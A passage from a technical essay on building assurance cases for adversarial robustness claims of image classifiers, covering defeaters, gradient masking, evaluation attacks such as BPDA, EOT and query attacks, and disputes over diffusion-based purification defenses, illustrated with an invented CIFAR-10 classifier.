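|---|---|---|---|---|
| A one-step attack does better than PGD | Inference rule | Undercutting | Unless PGD got stuck at a poor optimum | Yes, if the one-step attack leaves at least 50% |
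| A black-box attack does better than PGD and leaves at least 50% | Inference rule | Undercutting | Unless PGD missed adversarial inputs that exist | Yes |
| A black-box attack does better than PGD and leaves less than 50% | Inference rule and claim | Undercutting and rebutting | Unless a black-box attack leaves less than 50% | No |
| PGD with no budget limit leaves some accuracy | Inference rule | Undercutting | Unless PGD fails even where adversarial inputs must exist | Yes |
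| Random sampling finds adversarial inputs that PGD missed | Inference rule | Undercutting | Unless PGD searches worse than chance | Yes, if at least 50% of images survive |
| PGD does no better with a much larger budget | Inference rule | Undercutting | Unless PGD cannot make use of its budget | Yes, if accuracy at 8/255 is at least 50% |
| The gradient has zero length | Inference rule | Undercutting | Unless the gradients gave PGD no direction | Yes |
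| The loss jumps about near the image | Inference rule | Undercutting | Unless PGD followed noise | Yes |
| Success is still rising when PGD stops | Inference rule | Undercutting | Unless PGD stopped too soon | Yes, if a longer run leaves at least 50% |
| PGD passes through an adversarial input but returns a harmless one | Evidence | Undermining | But the count leaves out inputs that PGD found | Yes, if the corrected count is at least 50% |
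| The tested file differs from the deployed one | Evidence | Undermining | But the tested model is not the deployed one | Yes |

A black-box attack that does better than PGD always undercuts the inference, because it shows that PGD missed adversarial inputs. It also rebuts the claim if it breaks enough images, but a few hundred missed inputs can discredit the PGD result and still leave the claim true.

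An attack must also stay within the threat model to rebut the claim. Carlini and colleagues write that an attack outside the stated limits may be useful research but does not break the defense. A transfer attack that left 40% accuracy at 16/255 would therefore not rebut a claim about 8/255. It would not undercut the PGD result at 8/255 either, since the adversarial inputs it found might all exceed that limit.

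### How strongly a symptom supports its defeater

The failure of an attack with no budget limit is the least direct symptom in the table, because an attack that fails over long distances may still search effectively within 8/255. The symptom undercuts the inference only to the extent that the unlimited and 8/255 searches fail for the same reason.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a way to weigh evidence that also works for symptoms. They compare how likely the evidence would be if a claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. With e for the symptom and d for the defeater, one of their measures is

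$$\frac{P(e\mid d)-P(e\mid \neg d)}{P(e\mid d)+P(e\mid \neg d)}$$

The result is close to 1 for strong evidence, near zero for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the defeater. A zero-length gradient is almost certain if the quantiser blocks the gradient and very unlikely otherwise, so it scores near 1. Suppose the attack with no budget limit fails 95% of the time when PGD also searches badly at 8/255, and 40% of the time when PGD searches well there (both figures are invented). The result is then 0.55/1.35, or about 0.4. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers on these probabilities and prefer informal judgments such as "high" or "low". Even an informal comparison should stop an evaluator from weighting the two symptoms equally.

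The same comparison explains why the 62% is now worthless as evidence. PGD never moved from its starting point, so it would have given an accuracy of about 62% whether the true robust accuracy were 55% or 5%. The measure of evidential support is near zero, and more runs of the same attack would not raise it.

### The invented classifier after two more tests

The transfer attack leaves 55% of the images unbroken, so it undercuts the inference from the PGD result without rebutting the claim. The developers should also check how many images survive both attacks. If PGD and the transfer attack broke entirely different images, only 17% would survive both, and the claim would be false even though neither attack refuted it alone. Here, the transfer attack broke every image that PGD broke (an invented result), so 5,500 images survive both.

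The developers then run PGD with no budget limit, starting from random pixels, and accuracy stalls at 12% (invented). An attack that never moved from those random pixels would give about the same result, because CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes and a classifier that gets no information from its input is right about 10% of the time. This is the result to expect from a zero gradient, though the developers might mistake the attack's success on 88% of the images for a search that almost worked.

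No attack has refuted the claim of 50%, but the 62% no longer supports it. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) treats high white-box accuracy with fair black-box accuracy as a sign of masked gradients mixed with some real robustness. That may be true of this classifier, but its 55% black-box accuracy is only another upper bound. Thermometer encoding, for example, did far worse under BPDA than in its transfer test. To rely on the 55%, the developers need a rule that connects it to the claim, and that rule will have defeaters too.

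### Seven defeaters

The developers' argument started with one defeater of each type, but two were too general to test. Gohar and colleagues complain that several published defeaters amount to little more than "Unless it doesn't work". Goodenough and colleagues refine such doubts and count only the narrowest, which they call leaves because they are at the ends of the argument's branches. They count six of the eight defeaters in their keypad argument because the other two have narrower replacements.

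The classifier's argument has seven leaf defeaters:

| Label | Defeater | Type | Grounds so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Unless the quantiser left the gradient-based attack without useful gradients | Undercutting | The quantiser itself and zero-length gradients on ten images |
| D2 | Unless the attack averaged over too few draws of the noise | Undercutting | The noise itself |
| D3 | Unless the search got stuck at a poor optimum | Undercutting | The two later tests, though D1 could explain both |
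| D4 | But the tested model is not the deployed one | Undermining | None |
| D5 | Unless a transfer attack leaves less than 50% | Rebutting | One transfer attack leaves 55% |
| D6 | Unless a query-based attack leaves less than 50% | Rebutting | None |
| D7 | Unless an attack class missing from this list succeeds | Undercutting | None specific |

A query-based attack, as in D6, submits inputs to the real model and uses the outputs to choose the next inputs. It needs no gradients or substitute model.

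D1, D2 and D3 all concern the gradient-based attack, but the order in which developers test them matters. While the gradient is zero on every draw, averaging over more draws still gives zero, so developers can't use it to test D2. D3 is also hard to judge, because an attack that never moves can't reach a point where it might get stuck. Pintor and colleagues recommend a similar order, fixing loss-landscape failures before running the attack on the full set of images.

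D4 affects more of the case than the other defeaters do. Gohar and colleagues note that one defeater can affect several parts of a case. If the developers tested the wrong file, all their results are about a different model, including the 55% from the transfer attack. The same would be true of any later test meant to remove D1, D2 or D3.

D7 is an undercutting defeater because it raises the doubt that the conclusion may not follow even if every listed attack fails. It looks like a rebutting defeater, since a successful attack of any kind would make the claim false, but it does not name an attack that anyone could run. Goodenough and colleagues classify a similar doubt in the keypad argument, that engineers may not have identified all the relevant design errors, as undercutting. If someone later finds an attack that breaks the classifier, the developers can name it in a new rebutting defeater.

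### How defeaters spread through an Assurance 2.0 case

In Assurance 2.0, as Bloomfield and colleagues describe it, a defeater can point at any node in the argument, including another defeater. They assess a case by which claim the defeater affects and whether anyone has shown the defeater to be true or false, and they don't use the three types in that assessment.

They also divide evidence into what a test measured and what the measurement means. For the classifier, the measured claim is that accuracy under PGD is 62%, and the useful claim is that at most half of the images are misclassified or have an adversarial input. An argument step explains why the measured claim supports the useful one. D1 challenges that step, so it affects the useful claim. D7 would challenge a side claim, which is an extra condition the argument needs. Here, the side claim is that the listed attacks are the only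 ones worth considering.

A defeater is a kind of claim, so like any claim it is true, false or unsupported. Bloomfield and colleagues call a defeater sustained if its supporting argument shows it to be true and refuted if an argument shows it to be false. Until someone has investigated it, a defeater is only a doubt and counts as unsupported. They call a defeater exact if it is the negation of the claim it challenges.

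| Value of the defeater | Effect of an ordinary defeater on the claim | Effect of an exact defeater on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| False (refuted) | None | The claim becomes true |
| Unsupported (a doubt) | The claim becomes unsupported | The claim becomes unsupported |
| True (sustained) | The claim becomes unsupported | The claim becomes false |

The effect then moves up the argument. An ordinary step makes its upper claim true only if all the claims below it are true, and otherwise leaves it unsupported. D1 is true, so the useful claim becomes unsupported, and so does the claim of 50% robust accuracy. D2 would have the same effect on its own, even though the developers have no test result to support it. A false claim lower down doesn't make the top claim false, because a conclusion can be true even if one argument for it fails.

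Suppose a later transfer attack left the classifier with 48% robust accuracy (an invented figure). D5 would then be true and the classifier would fail to meet its claim, but because D5 is an ordinary defeater, the rules would mark the claim only as unsupported, as they would for an untested doubt. Bloomfield and colleagues explain that an ordinary defeater may cast doubt on a claim without contradicting it, so a true one does not by itself show that the claim is false. To record that the claim is false, the developers would have to add an exact defeater, "the classifier has less than 50% robust accuracy", and mark it as exact by hand.

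A defeater can also have defeaters. The developers might support D3 by pointing to the attack that stalled at 12%, and a reviewer could reply that the attack never moved, so it is not evidence of poor optima. If the reviewer is right, D3 loses its support but is not shown to be false. It goes back to being a doubt, and the claim above it remains unsupported.

A single active (unresolved) defeater leaves the whole case open. Eliminative argumentation is less strict. Goodenough and colleagues score their keypad claim 4|6 and list the two remaining doubts, without requiring anyone to settle them first.

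Because D1 is sustained, the developers must change the case. They can replace the PGD run with an attack that gets past the quantiser, or change the classifier or the claim about it. Bloomfield and colleagues would let them accept an insignificant flaw as a residual risk, but D1 removes the only evidence the developers had offered for their claim. After the change, they can mark D1 as addressed and keep it as a comment, with a note on what went wrong and how they fixed it. Keeping both addressed and refuted defeaters lets a later reviewer with the same doubt find the answer.

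A new attack can reopen a closed assurance case. *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (2024) argues that a robustness case for a language model has to be updated with new attacks and a reassessment of the model's safeguards against them. In Assurance 2.0, a reviewer who learns of a new attack can add it as a doubt, and the top claim is unsupported until someone investigates it.

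## Which attacks remove a defeater, and how can that evidence fail?

D5 and D6 each name a kind of attack that might reduce the invented classifier's accuracy to below 50%. The developers can write a rebutting defeater of this form for every attack class they know. To remove one, they have to run the attack competently and find that the classifier still classifies at least half of the images correctly.

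Anyone can verify a successful attack by checking that the altered image is within the perturbation budget and that the model mislabels it. A failed attack is evidence only if the attack was a good one, so every failure is open to a second-level defeater, a reason to doubt the evidence that removed the first defeater. Each attack class has a typical second-level defeater, because each depends on a choice the evaluator can get wrong, such as how many random samples to draw.

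### BPDA

Athalye and colleagues designed BPDA for models in which one component has no useful derivative. Suppose a model computes f(g(x)), where g is a preprocessor and f is the network behind it. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the pixels is the gradient of f multiplied by the derivative of g. If g rounds its input, its derivative is zero almost everywhere, and so is the product. But rounding leaves the image looking much the same, so g(x) ≈ x, and the attacker can replace the derivative of g with 1, the derivative of the identity function:

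$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}}\ \approx\ \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The left side is the gradient the attacker wants at the current image x̂. To compute the right side, the attacker runs x̂ through the real preprocessor, computes the network's gradient at the output g(x̂), and uses it to update x̂ as if there were no preprocessor.

The general version works on any layer. The attacker runs the real layer on the forward pass and, on the backward pass, uses the derivative of a differentiable stand-in that behaves roughly like the layer. The smooth ramp in the thermometer attack was one such stand-in. Using the stand-in on both passes was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and did not work at all against PixelDefend. A likely reason is that the network then receives inputs it would never receive in real use, so its gradients are those of a different model.

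One of the 2018 defenses proposed five image transformations, including JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction, which rounds pixel values much as the invented quantiser does. Athalye and colleagues used the identity function as the stand-in for both and bypassed each of the five. Even with the strongest transformation, accuracy fell to 0% at the smallest budget the defense's designers had considered.

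When BPDA fails, the natural second-level defeater is "Unless the stand-in was too unlike the component it replaced". The identity function is a better stand-in for fine rounding than for coarse rounding. Suppose the invented classifier rounds to eight evenly spaced levels, about 36 apart on the scale from 0 to 255. An attacker who can move a value by up to eight can push it over a rounding boundary only if it starts within eight of one, which is true of about 44% of values if they are spread evenly. The rest round to the same level as before, yet using the identity assumes that every small change alters the output. The attack may still work, because the forward pass uses the real rounding, but the developers should also try a closer stand-in, such as a smooth staircase function.

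Sometimes an evaluator can use a defense's own gradient instead of approximating it. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, attacked DISCO, a defense that restores images with a learned function. DISCO kept 47% accuracy under BPDA, which approximates the gradient, but 0% when the attack used DISCO's own gradient. An evaluator who ran only BPDA would have wrongly removed a true defeater.

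### EOT

EOT averages the gradient over a model's random draws. With t for a transformation drawn from the distribution T,

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\,f(t(x))\;=\;\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\,\nabla_x f(t(x))\;\approx\;\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

The attacker wants the gradient of the model's average output, which is the left side of the equation. Because of the equality, they can average gradients instead, and the approximation replaces the full average with an average over k random draws. At each PGD step, the attacker draws k new transformations, averages the gradients they give, and uses the result to update the image.

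Drawing new random samples at each step matters, as one of the 2018 defenses showed. It resized each image at random and padded it with zeros. Its designers' strongest attack optimised against a small fixed set of these transformations and left 32.8% accuracy. They called an attack on the full range "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues found that the designers' attack had overfitted to its fixed set. With new draws at each step, accuracy fell to 0% at a budget of 0.031, even when success required the model to be wrong ten times out of ten.

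EOT also broke stochastic activation pruning, which switches off neurons at random. With ten draws per step, the attack cut accuracy to 9% at a perturbation budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031.

A failed EOT attack leaves open the doubt "Unless k was too small", where k is the number of draws averaged. The error in that average is inversely proportional to the square root of k, so quadrupling k halves it. Evaluators can test the doubt by raising k until accuracy stops falling.

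Averaging over more draws does not help if different draws have different weaknesses. Suppose that on 60% of draws a model's loss peaks when the attacker's change r is 1, that on the other 40% it peaks when r is −1, and that the loss falls with the square of the distance from each peak. The average loss then peaks at 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. A change of 0.2 might never fool the model, even though a change of 1 fools it on 60% of draws. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, prove more generally that EOT does worse than an attack on one group of draws if the two groups' best changes are far enough apart. Their attack estimates which draws share a weakness and gives their gradients more weight.

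### Reparameterisation and Defense-GAN

If gradients vanish or explode inside a preprocessor's optimisation loop, reparameterisation avoids the loop by limiting the search to images that the preprocessor g would leave unchanged. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), where h is differentiable and g(h(z)) = h(z). The classifier's output f(g(h(z))) then equals f(h(z)), and the attacker searches over z instead of pixels.

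Athalye and colleagues tried this on Defense-GAN, which protects a classifier of handwritten digits. A generator network turns a vector into a picture of a digit. For each input, Defense-GAN searches for the vector whose picture is closest to the input and passes that picture to the classifier. Its designers had attacked the system through the unrolled search. They fooled the weakest version only 30% of the time and the strongest less than 5% of the time. Such low success rates are a symptom of masking because the attack had no limit on the size of the change.

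The new attack searched for a vector that minimises

$$\|G(z)-x\|_2^2 + c\cdot\ell(G(z))$$

The first term keeps the generated image close to the original, the second is small when the classifier gets the image wrong, and c sets the balance between them. The attack found an adversarial image every time. The average change was 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for an undefended classifier, so restricting the attacker to the generator's own images added little protection.

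Defense-GAN would have passed these pictures to the classifier unchanged if its search were perfect. Because the search is imperfect, it replaced them with other pictures, and the attack failed against the working system. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA, with the identity function standing in for the defense in the backward pass, and reduced accuracy to 55%.

An assurance case should record both results. The first attack refuted the principle behind Defense-GAN, which was that adversarial inputs lie outside the set of images the generator can make. An argument that relied on this principle would have lost its support, but a claim of 50% accuracy for the working system could still be true. That claim would depend on the search being imprecise, so improving the search might make the system easier to attack. The second-level defeater for reparameterisation, which was true in this case,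 is "Unless the preprocessor changes the images that the attack assumed it would leave alone".

### Transfer attacks

A transfer attack works only to the extent that the substitute model and the target share weaknesses, so a failed attack leaves open the doubt "Unless the substitute was too unlike the target". An undefended network is the easiest substitute to obtain, but it is often a poor match for a defended model. A closer substitute has the same architecture and training data as the target and includes a differentiable version of the defense. Evaluators can also try several substitutes.

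Attack software can also weaken a transfer test. Pintor and colleagues point out that AutoAttack, the standard suite, leads to flawed results in these tests because it returns the original image if it fails to fool the model it is attacking. If the attack narrowly fails to fool the substitute, the evaluator submits an unaltered image to the real model, although the altered one might have fooled it.

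### Query attacks

Score-based query attacks use the model's class probabilities, and decision-based ones use only its final label.

Many score-based attacks estimate the gradient from differences between scores. The attacker picks a random direction v, moves the image a small distance δ forwards and backwards along it, and compares the losses:

$$\hat{g}=\frac{L(x+\delta v)-L(x-\delta v)}{2\delta}\,v$$

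The fraction estimates the slope along v, and the attacker averages this estimate over many directions. SPSA, a common attack of this type, sets each entry of v to 1 or −1 at random. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so one direction gives very little information about the gradient. For a single step on a model without noise, averaging over about 3,000 directions (6,000 queries) gives an estimate with a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to the true gradient. Attacks can succeed with much rougher estimates, but "Unless the attack had too few queries" is still a serious doubt.

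δ is hard to choose for the invented classifier. If δ is too small, both images round to the same values and the estimated slope is only noise, which dividing by a small δ magnifies. A larger δ crosses more rounding boundaries, but the slope then describes a wider region around the image.

The Boundary Attack, the best-known decision-based attack, starts from an image that the model already mislabels and moves it towards the original in small steps, rejecting any step that restores the right label. If the model is randomised, a single unrepresentative answer can make the attack wrongly accept or reject a step, so the attacker may need to repeat each query and take a majority vote.

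Limiting queries is reasonable if the claim covers only attackers with limited access to the model, but a white-box claim has no such limit. Athalye and colleagues argue that artificially restricting an attacker's computing power is not meaningful, because a defense that takes ten seconds to break instead of one is no more robust.

Query attacks also have to target the defended model. Tiwari, Madan and colleagues (2020), in *REGroup*, replaced the final output of a trained network with a vote among its last few layers. To rule out gradient masking, they tested the defense with SPSA, the Boundary Attack and an attack that shifts and rotates images. On one network, REGroup kept 71%, 50% and 36% accuracy against the three attacks, and they concluded that it does not mask gradients. But they counted only images on which each attack had succeeded, and the network's ordinary output scored 0% on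 those images. This suggests that the attacks queried the undefended output rather than the vote. If so, these were transfer attacks, and we still don't know whether REGroup itself would withstand a query attack.

### AutoAttack and adaptive attacks

AutoAttack, by Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, runs four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and one is a score-based query attack that changes random squares of the image. The suite needs little tuning, so designers have few chances to weaken it by choosing bad settings.

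AutoAttack's fixed design is also a weakness, because it raises the doubt "Unless the attack ignored how this particular defense works". Lee and Kim tested it on DiffPure, a randomized defense that cleans each input with an image generator. DiffPure kept 63.6% accuracy under AutoAttack but only 46.8% under PGD with EOT, an older and simpler attack. Clearing a defeater with AutoAttack alone would therefore have been a mistake.

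An adaptive attack is meant to remove this doubt. The attacker designs it after the defense is final, using everything they know about the defense. If the attack succeeds and the designers respond by adjusting a setting, the changed defense needs a new adaptive attack. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to the final evaluation of a model on its test data.

An adaptive attack can fail even against a weak defence. One 2018 paper proposed a detector that measures how far an input lies from its nearest neighbours inside the network. The paper tested the detector with an attack that included the detector's score in its loss, and the attack never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and looked for images that the classifier would mislabel with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of those images as harmless, compared with 98% of ordinary ones. The first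 attack had failed because it followed the gradient of the distance to the image's current neighbours, which does not lead towards better neighbours. A reviewer therefore has to examine how the designers of a defence adapted their attack to it.

### The dispute over diffusion-based purification

Diffusion models generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. DiffPure, a purification defense, uses the same process to clean an input. It adds enough noise to obscure an attacker's changes, removes the noise step by step and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. Its designers reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025).

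The true gradient is hard to compute because it has to pass back through hundreds of denoising steps, each of which runs a deep network. Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, note that the identity is an ineffective stand-in for this process and that a better one is hard to find. Memory is another obstacle, since an ordinary gradient computation stores every layer of every step. Kang and colleagues saved only the intermediate images and recomputed the steps one at a time on the way back. With x′ₜ for the image at noise level t, each step applies the chain rule once:

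$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x'_{t+1}}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial x'_{t}}\,\frac{\partial x'_{t}}{\partial x'_{t+1}}$$

DiffPure's designers had used the adjoint method, which approximates the gradient by solving a second differential equation. Lee and Kim found that its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. They replaced it with a surrogate process that removes the same noise in fewer, larger steps and whose gradient they could compute directly. Under PGD with EOT, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.4% with the adjoint method and 46.8% with the surrogate. The accuracy of GDMP, a related defense that uses the input to guide the denoising, fell from 75.6% under BPDA to 24.1%.

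Later work questioned these corrected attacks too. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) computed exact gradients through the whole process and also found both defenses weaker than their designers had claimed. *ADBM* (2024) judged both the surrogate and an earlier attempt at the full gradient insufficient. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) then reported errors in every earlier implementation of the exact gradient. In some, a rounding difference made the backward pass run the network at slightly different noise levels from the forward pass.

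The worst error involved MimicDiffusion, a defense that generates each image from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. The guidance is a gradient, so an attacker has to differentiate it a second time, which standard software does not do by default. Earlier attacks therefore missed the only path from the input to the output. Accuracy fell from the reported 92.67% to 25.78% when measured with correct gradients and a majority vote over 128 purified copies.

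For DiffPure, Kassis and colleagues separate the effect of the gradient from that of the scoring rule. The figures below are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with ten purified copies of each image.

| Gradient used in the attack | Accuracy if all ten copies must be right | Accuracy by majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 32.81% | 72.27% |
| Corrected exact gradient | 17.19% | 39.45% |

Under the majority rule, accuracy measured with BPDA was 33 points too high. With the corrected gradient, switching from the strict rule to the majority rule raised accuracy by 22 points. The strict rule suits a login system, where an attacker can resubmit the same image until it works, and the majority rule suits a classifier that decides by majority vote. Wang and colleagues found that scoring DiffPure on a single purification overstated its robustness to ten resubmissions by 17.9 points.

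Kassis and colleagues used only 256 images, so the 95% interval around 39.45% extends about six percentage points either way, but the gap between the results for the different gradients is far too large to be due to chance.

The two groups disagree about what else an attacker needs. Wang and colleagues say that conflicting draws make plain EOT ineffective against diffusion purification. When Kassis and colleagues ran both attacks with corrected gradients, the selective attack left 38.28% on DiffPure, which differed from plain EOT's result by three images. On GDMP it did worse than plain EOT, leaving 25.39% instead of 16.8%. Draws can conflict in principle, but these results suggest that faulty gradients caused more of the trouble in practice.

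Kassis and colleagues also built an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, and it reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 3% even under majority voting. The attack limits how different the image looks by a perceptual measure but does not keep each pixel's change within 8/255, so it doesn't rebut a claim about that budget. It still matters to anyone who wants to deploy the defense.

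An attacker can also train a network to imitate the purifier and use that network as the stand-in. This failed in *Keep It Real* (2025), probably because the imitation didn't capture how much the purifier's outputs vary. Computing gradients directly through a weaker version of the purifier, with nine denoising steps, gave an estimated worst-case accuracy of 14.1%.

Not all new defenses have adopted the stricter tests. *NADD* (2026) still uses the surrogate process, with 20 draws for EOT, and calls it the most precise approximation available. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) goes further and accepts that earlier claims were often inflated. Its defense cleans an image by optimising it against denoised versions at several noise levels. An attacker has to differentiate through that optimisation, which takes higher-order gradients, and Wesego and Rooshenas found that leaving these out can severely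 inflate the results. They report that their defense improves on earlier purifiers under PGD with EOT, BPDA with EOT, AutoAttack with EOT and the DiffBreak attack. Because these results come from the defense's designers, the same doubt applies about how well the attacks fitted the defense.

### Finishing the invented classifier's tests

The developers now replace their original PGD run with one that uses BPDA for the rounding and EOT for the noise. With q for the quantiser and ηᵢ for one draw of the noise, the attack follows

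$$\hat{g}(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_u L(f(u),y)\big|_{u=q(x)+\eta_i}$$

For each draw, the attack rounds the image, adds the noise and computes the gradient at u, the input the network receives. It then averages the k gradients and applies the result to the original pixels.

This white-box attack leaves 53% accuracy, and a score-based query attack leaves 59% (both invented). The white-box attack is now stronger than the transfer attack, which left 55%. With no budget limit, it reduces accuracy to 0% (invented), while the earlier attempt stalled at 12%. If the developers count an image as lost when any attack breaks it, 51% of the images survive (invented).

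The table shows what removes each of the first six defeaters. All its figures are invented.

| Defeater | What removes it | Check on the second-level doubt |
|---|---|---|
| D1, useless gradients | BPDA gives non-zero gradients on all ten sampled images and leaves 53% | A smooth staircase in place of the identity also leaves 53% |
| D2, too few noise draws | EOT with 40 draws per step | 160 draws also leave 53% |
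| D3, a poor optimum | The unbounded attack reaches 0%, and the bounded attack has converged | Twice the steps and ten random restarts break almost no new images |
| D4, the wrong model | An identity check on the deployed model | Both copies give the same outputs on the same inputs and noise |
| D5, a transfer attack | The best transfer attack leaves 55% | Two closer substitutes do no better |
| D6, a query attack | The query attack leaves 59% | Twice as many queries lower accuracy by less than a point |

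No attack can remove D4. Instead, the developers compare cryptographic hashes of the weights, preprocessing code and settings in the tested and deployed copies. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of a file changes. Matching files can still behave differently on different hardware or software versions, so the developers also run both copies with the same random seed.

The evidence against D3 is the weakest. The white-box attack broke 4,700 images and all the attacks together broke 4,900, so the white-box attack missed at least 200 adversarial inputs that a weaker attack found. The developers already count those 200 as broken. But 5,100 images survive and the claim needs 5,000, so another 101 adversarial inputs that every attack missed would make the claim false. A reviewer could reasonably challenge the decision to mark D3 as removed. The evidence against D6 has a similar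 weakness, because noise hampers query attacks even when adversarial inputs are common.

The majority rule adds some uncertainty. If the developers score each final image on a hypothetical 1,001 new noise draws, an image that the classifier mislabels under 52% of possible draws will pass as correct about one time in ten. The developers should rescore any image whose result is close to half, using more draws.

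If the claim is about photographs in general, the 51% is also a sample estimate. With 10,000 images, its standard error is half a percentage point, so the 95% interval is about 50.0% to 52.0%. That interval reflects how the result might vary with different test images under the same attacks, but not how it might change under a better attack.

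## How reliable are the checks?

With BPDA and EOT, the white-box attack on the invented classifier outperforms the black-box attacks and reduces accuracy to 0% when the perturbation budget is unlimited. The symptoms that discredited the first PGD run are gone. How much this should reassure the developers depends on the checks' miss rate, which is the share of masked models that show no symptom, and on how often a better attack has broken a defense that passed the checks.

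### What seven masked defenses can show

Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defenses relied on gradient masking, but they warned that their list of symptoms might not describe every case perfectly. Their sample cannot show how often the list misses masking, because it counts only the masking they exposed. Attackers have less reason to re-examine a masked defense that shows no symptoms, so people are more likely to keep believing it is robust.

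Suppose that a share s of masked defenses show a symptom, and that attackers expose those with probability p₁ and the rest with probability p₀. Among the exposed defenses, the share that show a symptom is

$$\frac{s\,p_1}{s\,p_1+(1-s)\,p_0}$$

If attackers never expose a masked defense that shows no symptom, p₀ is zero and every known case shows a symptom, whatever the value of s. With the invented values s = 0.6, p₁ = 0.9 and p₀ = 0.1, 93% of known cases show a symptom even though the checks miss 40% of all cases.

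The sample of seven is also small. Even if all seven had shown a symptom and attackers were equally good at exposing cases with and without symptoms, the miss rate could be as high as 35% at 95% confidence, because 0.65<sup>7</sup> is about 0.05.

Some of the original evaluations were too limited to show a symptom, so its absence from them means little. The evaluation of stochastic activation pruning, for example, used only one gradient step, so there was no multi-step result to compare it with.

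Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network is the one good example of a clean result that held up. They had run every check on the list, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute their claim. The network kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031. The other defense whose claim held up, cascade adversarial training, had a claimed accuracy of only 16% at 0.015.

### Thirteen defenses with better evaluations

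Evaluations improved quickly after 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that almost no defenses faced an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They still circumvented all thirteen defenses they took from three leading machine-learning conferences. Each defense had to illustrate a different idea, so the sample is not random. However, they report on every defense they initially selected, and they had expected at least one to survive.

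The table covers seven of the thirteen. The budget is about 8/255 except for ensemble diversity, where it is 0.01.

| Defense | What the original evaluation showed | Original result | Result of the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes | Nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5 | 57% accuracy | Under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | Only ten PGD steps, and better results than a leading adversarially trained model | 48% accuracy | 0% |
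| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | Transfer attacks but no query attacks | 50% accuracy | 0.16% |
| Mixup inference | An adaptive attack that did little better than one that ignored the defense | About 57% accuracy | 43.9% |
| ME-Net with adversarial training | Two adaptive attacks that did worse than PGD with BPDA | 50% accuracy | 32% |
| The Odds are Odd | No clear warning sign | 71% of attacks detected | 0% detected |
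| Asymmetrical adversarial training | No clear warning sign | 30% accuracy | 11% |

The designers of the error-correcting codes ran a check but misread it. Accuracy fell steeply as the budget grew, and they took this as evidence against masking. At a budget of 0.5, however, an attacker can turn any image solid grey, so the remaining accuracy of nearly 40% means the attack failed. The cause was a numerically unstable series of operations at the end of the network. For two more of the thirteen, a generative classifier and a detector of altered speech recordings, the published results also included attacks with very large or unlimited budgets that did not fully succeed, so the check exposed a problem in all three cases, but nobody acted on it.

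In other cases, nobody had run the check. Pintor and colleagues later ran an attack with no budget limit, and it failed on three of the thirteen defenses: k-Winners-Take-All, ensemble diversity and Turning a Weakness into a Strength. The original evaluators could have found this symptom with the same attack, so these three cases don't count as misses.

The last two defenses in the table are more worrying. The Odds are Odd adds noise to an image and rejects it if the class scores change in a suspicious way. PGD produces images that the model classifies with unusual confidence, while attacks that look for the smallest change produce images that noise easily disturbs. The detector could recognise both kinds of image. Tramèr and colleagues made images whose class scores, averaged over the noise, matched those of an ordinary image from another class. Their attack always fooled the classifier,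 and the detector never caught it. The original evaluation had also used EOT, but with the wrong objective.

Asymmetrical adversarial training gives each class its own detector. The classifier picks a class, and that class's detector decides whether to accept the image. Once the designers' attack had fooled the classifier, it tried to raise the score of whichever wrong-class detector scored highest, even if the classifier had picked a different class, which wasted part of the perturbation budget. Tramèr and colleagues attacked one class at a time and reduced accuracy from 30% to 11%. The designers had also run an attack with no budget limit, which produced recognisable images of the target class, but they ran it only on individual detectors, not on the whole defense.

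Attacks can fail even when gradients are not masked. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a loss can be such a poor proxy for the attacker's goal that even maximising it perfectly would not produce a successful attack. Comparing several attacks that share this loss is unlikely to reveal the problem, because they all maximise the wrong quantity. A model with no masking symptoms may therefore have much lower robust accuracy than its evaluation suggests.

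Transfer attacks are a common check, but even the best typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually cannot disprove a claim of less than about 50% accuracy under attack. They could more easily disprove a higher figure, such as the roughly 80% that the designers of thermometer encoding measured. The invented classifier's claim of 50% is at the limit. Its best transfer attack left 55% accuracy (invented), but a transfer attack might well have failed on more than half the images even if the claim were false. The removal of D5 is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears.

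### "Ensemble Everything Everywhere"

This defense copies an image at several resolutions, adds noise to the copies, and combines predictions from several layers of the network using an operation called CrossMax. Its designers claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with a hundred classes. They also had evidence that seemed to rule out masking. An attack targeting the class "cat", starting from a blank image with no budget limit, produced cat-like features, so the gradients were evidently useful over long distances.

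*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* tested models trained with the designers' public code. These models scored slightly lower than the published figures. The results below are for 100 images at 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
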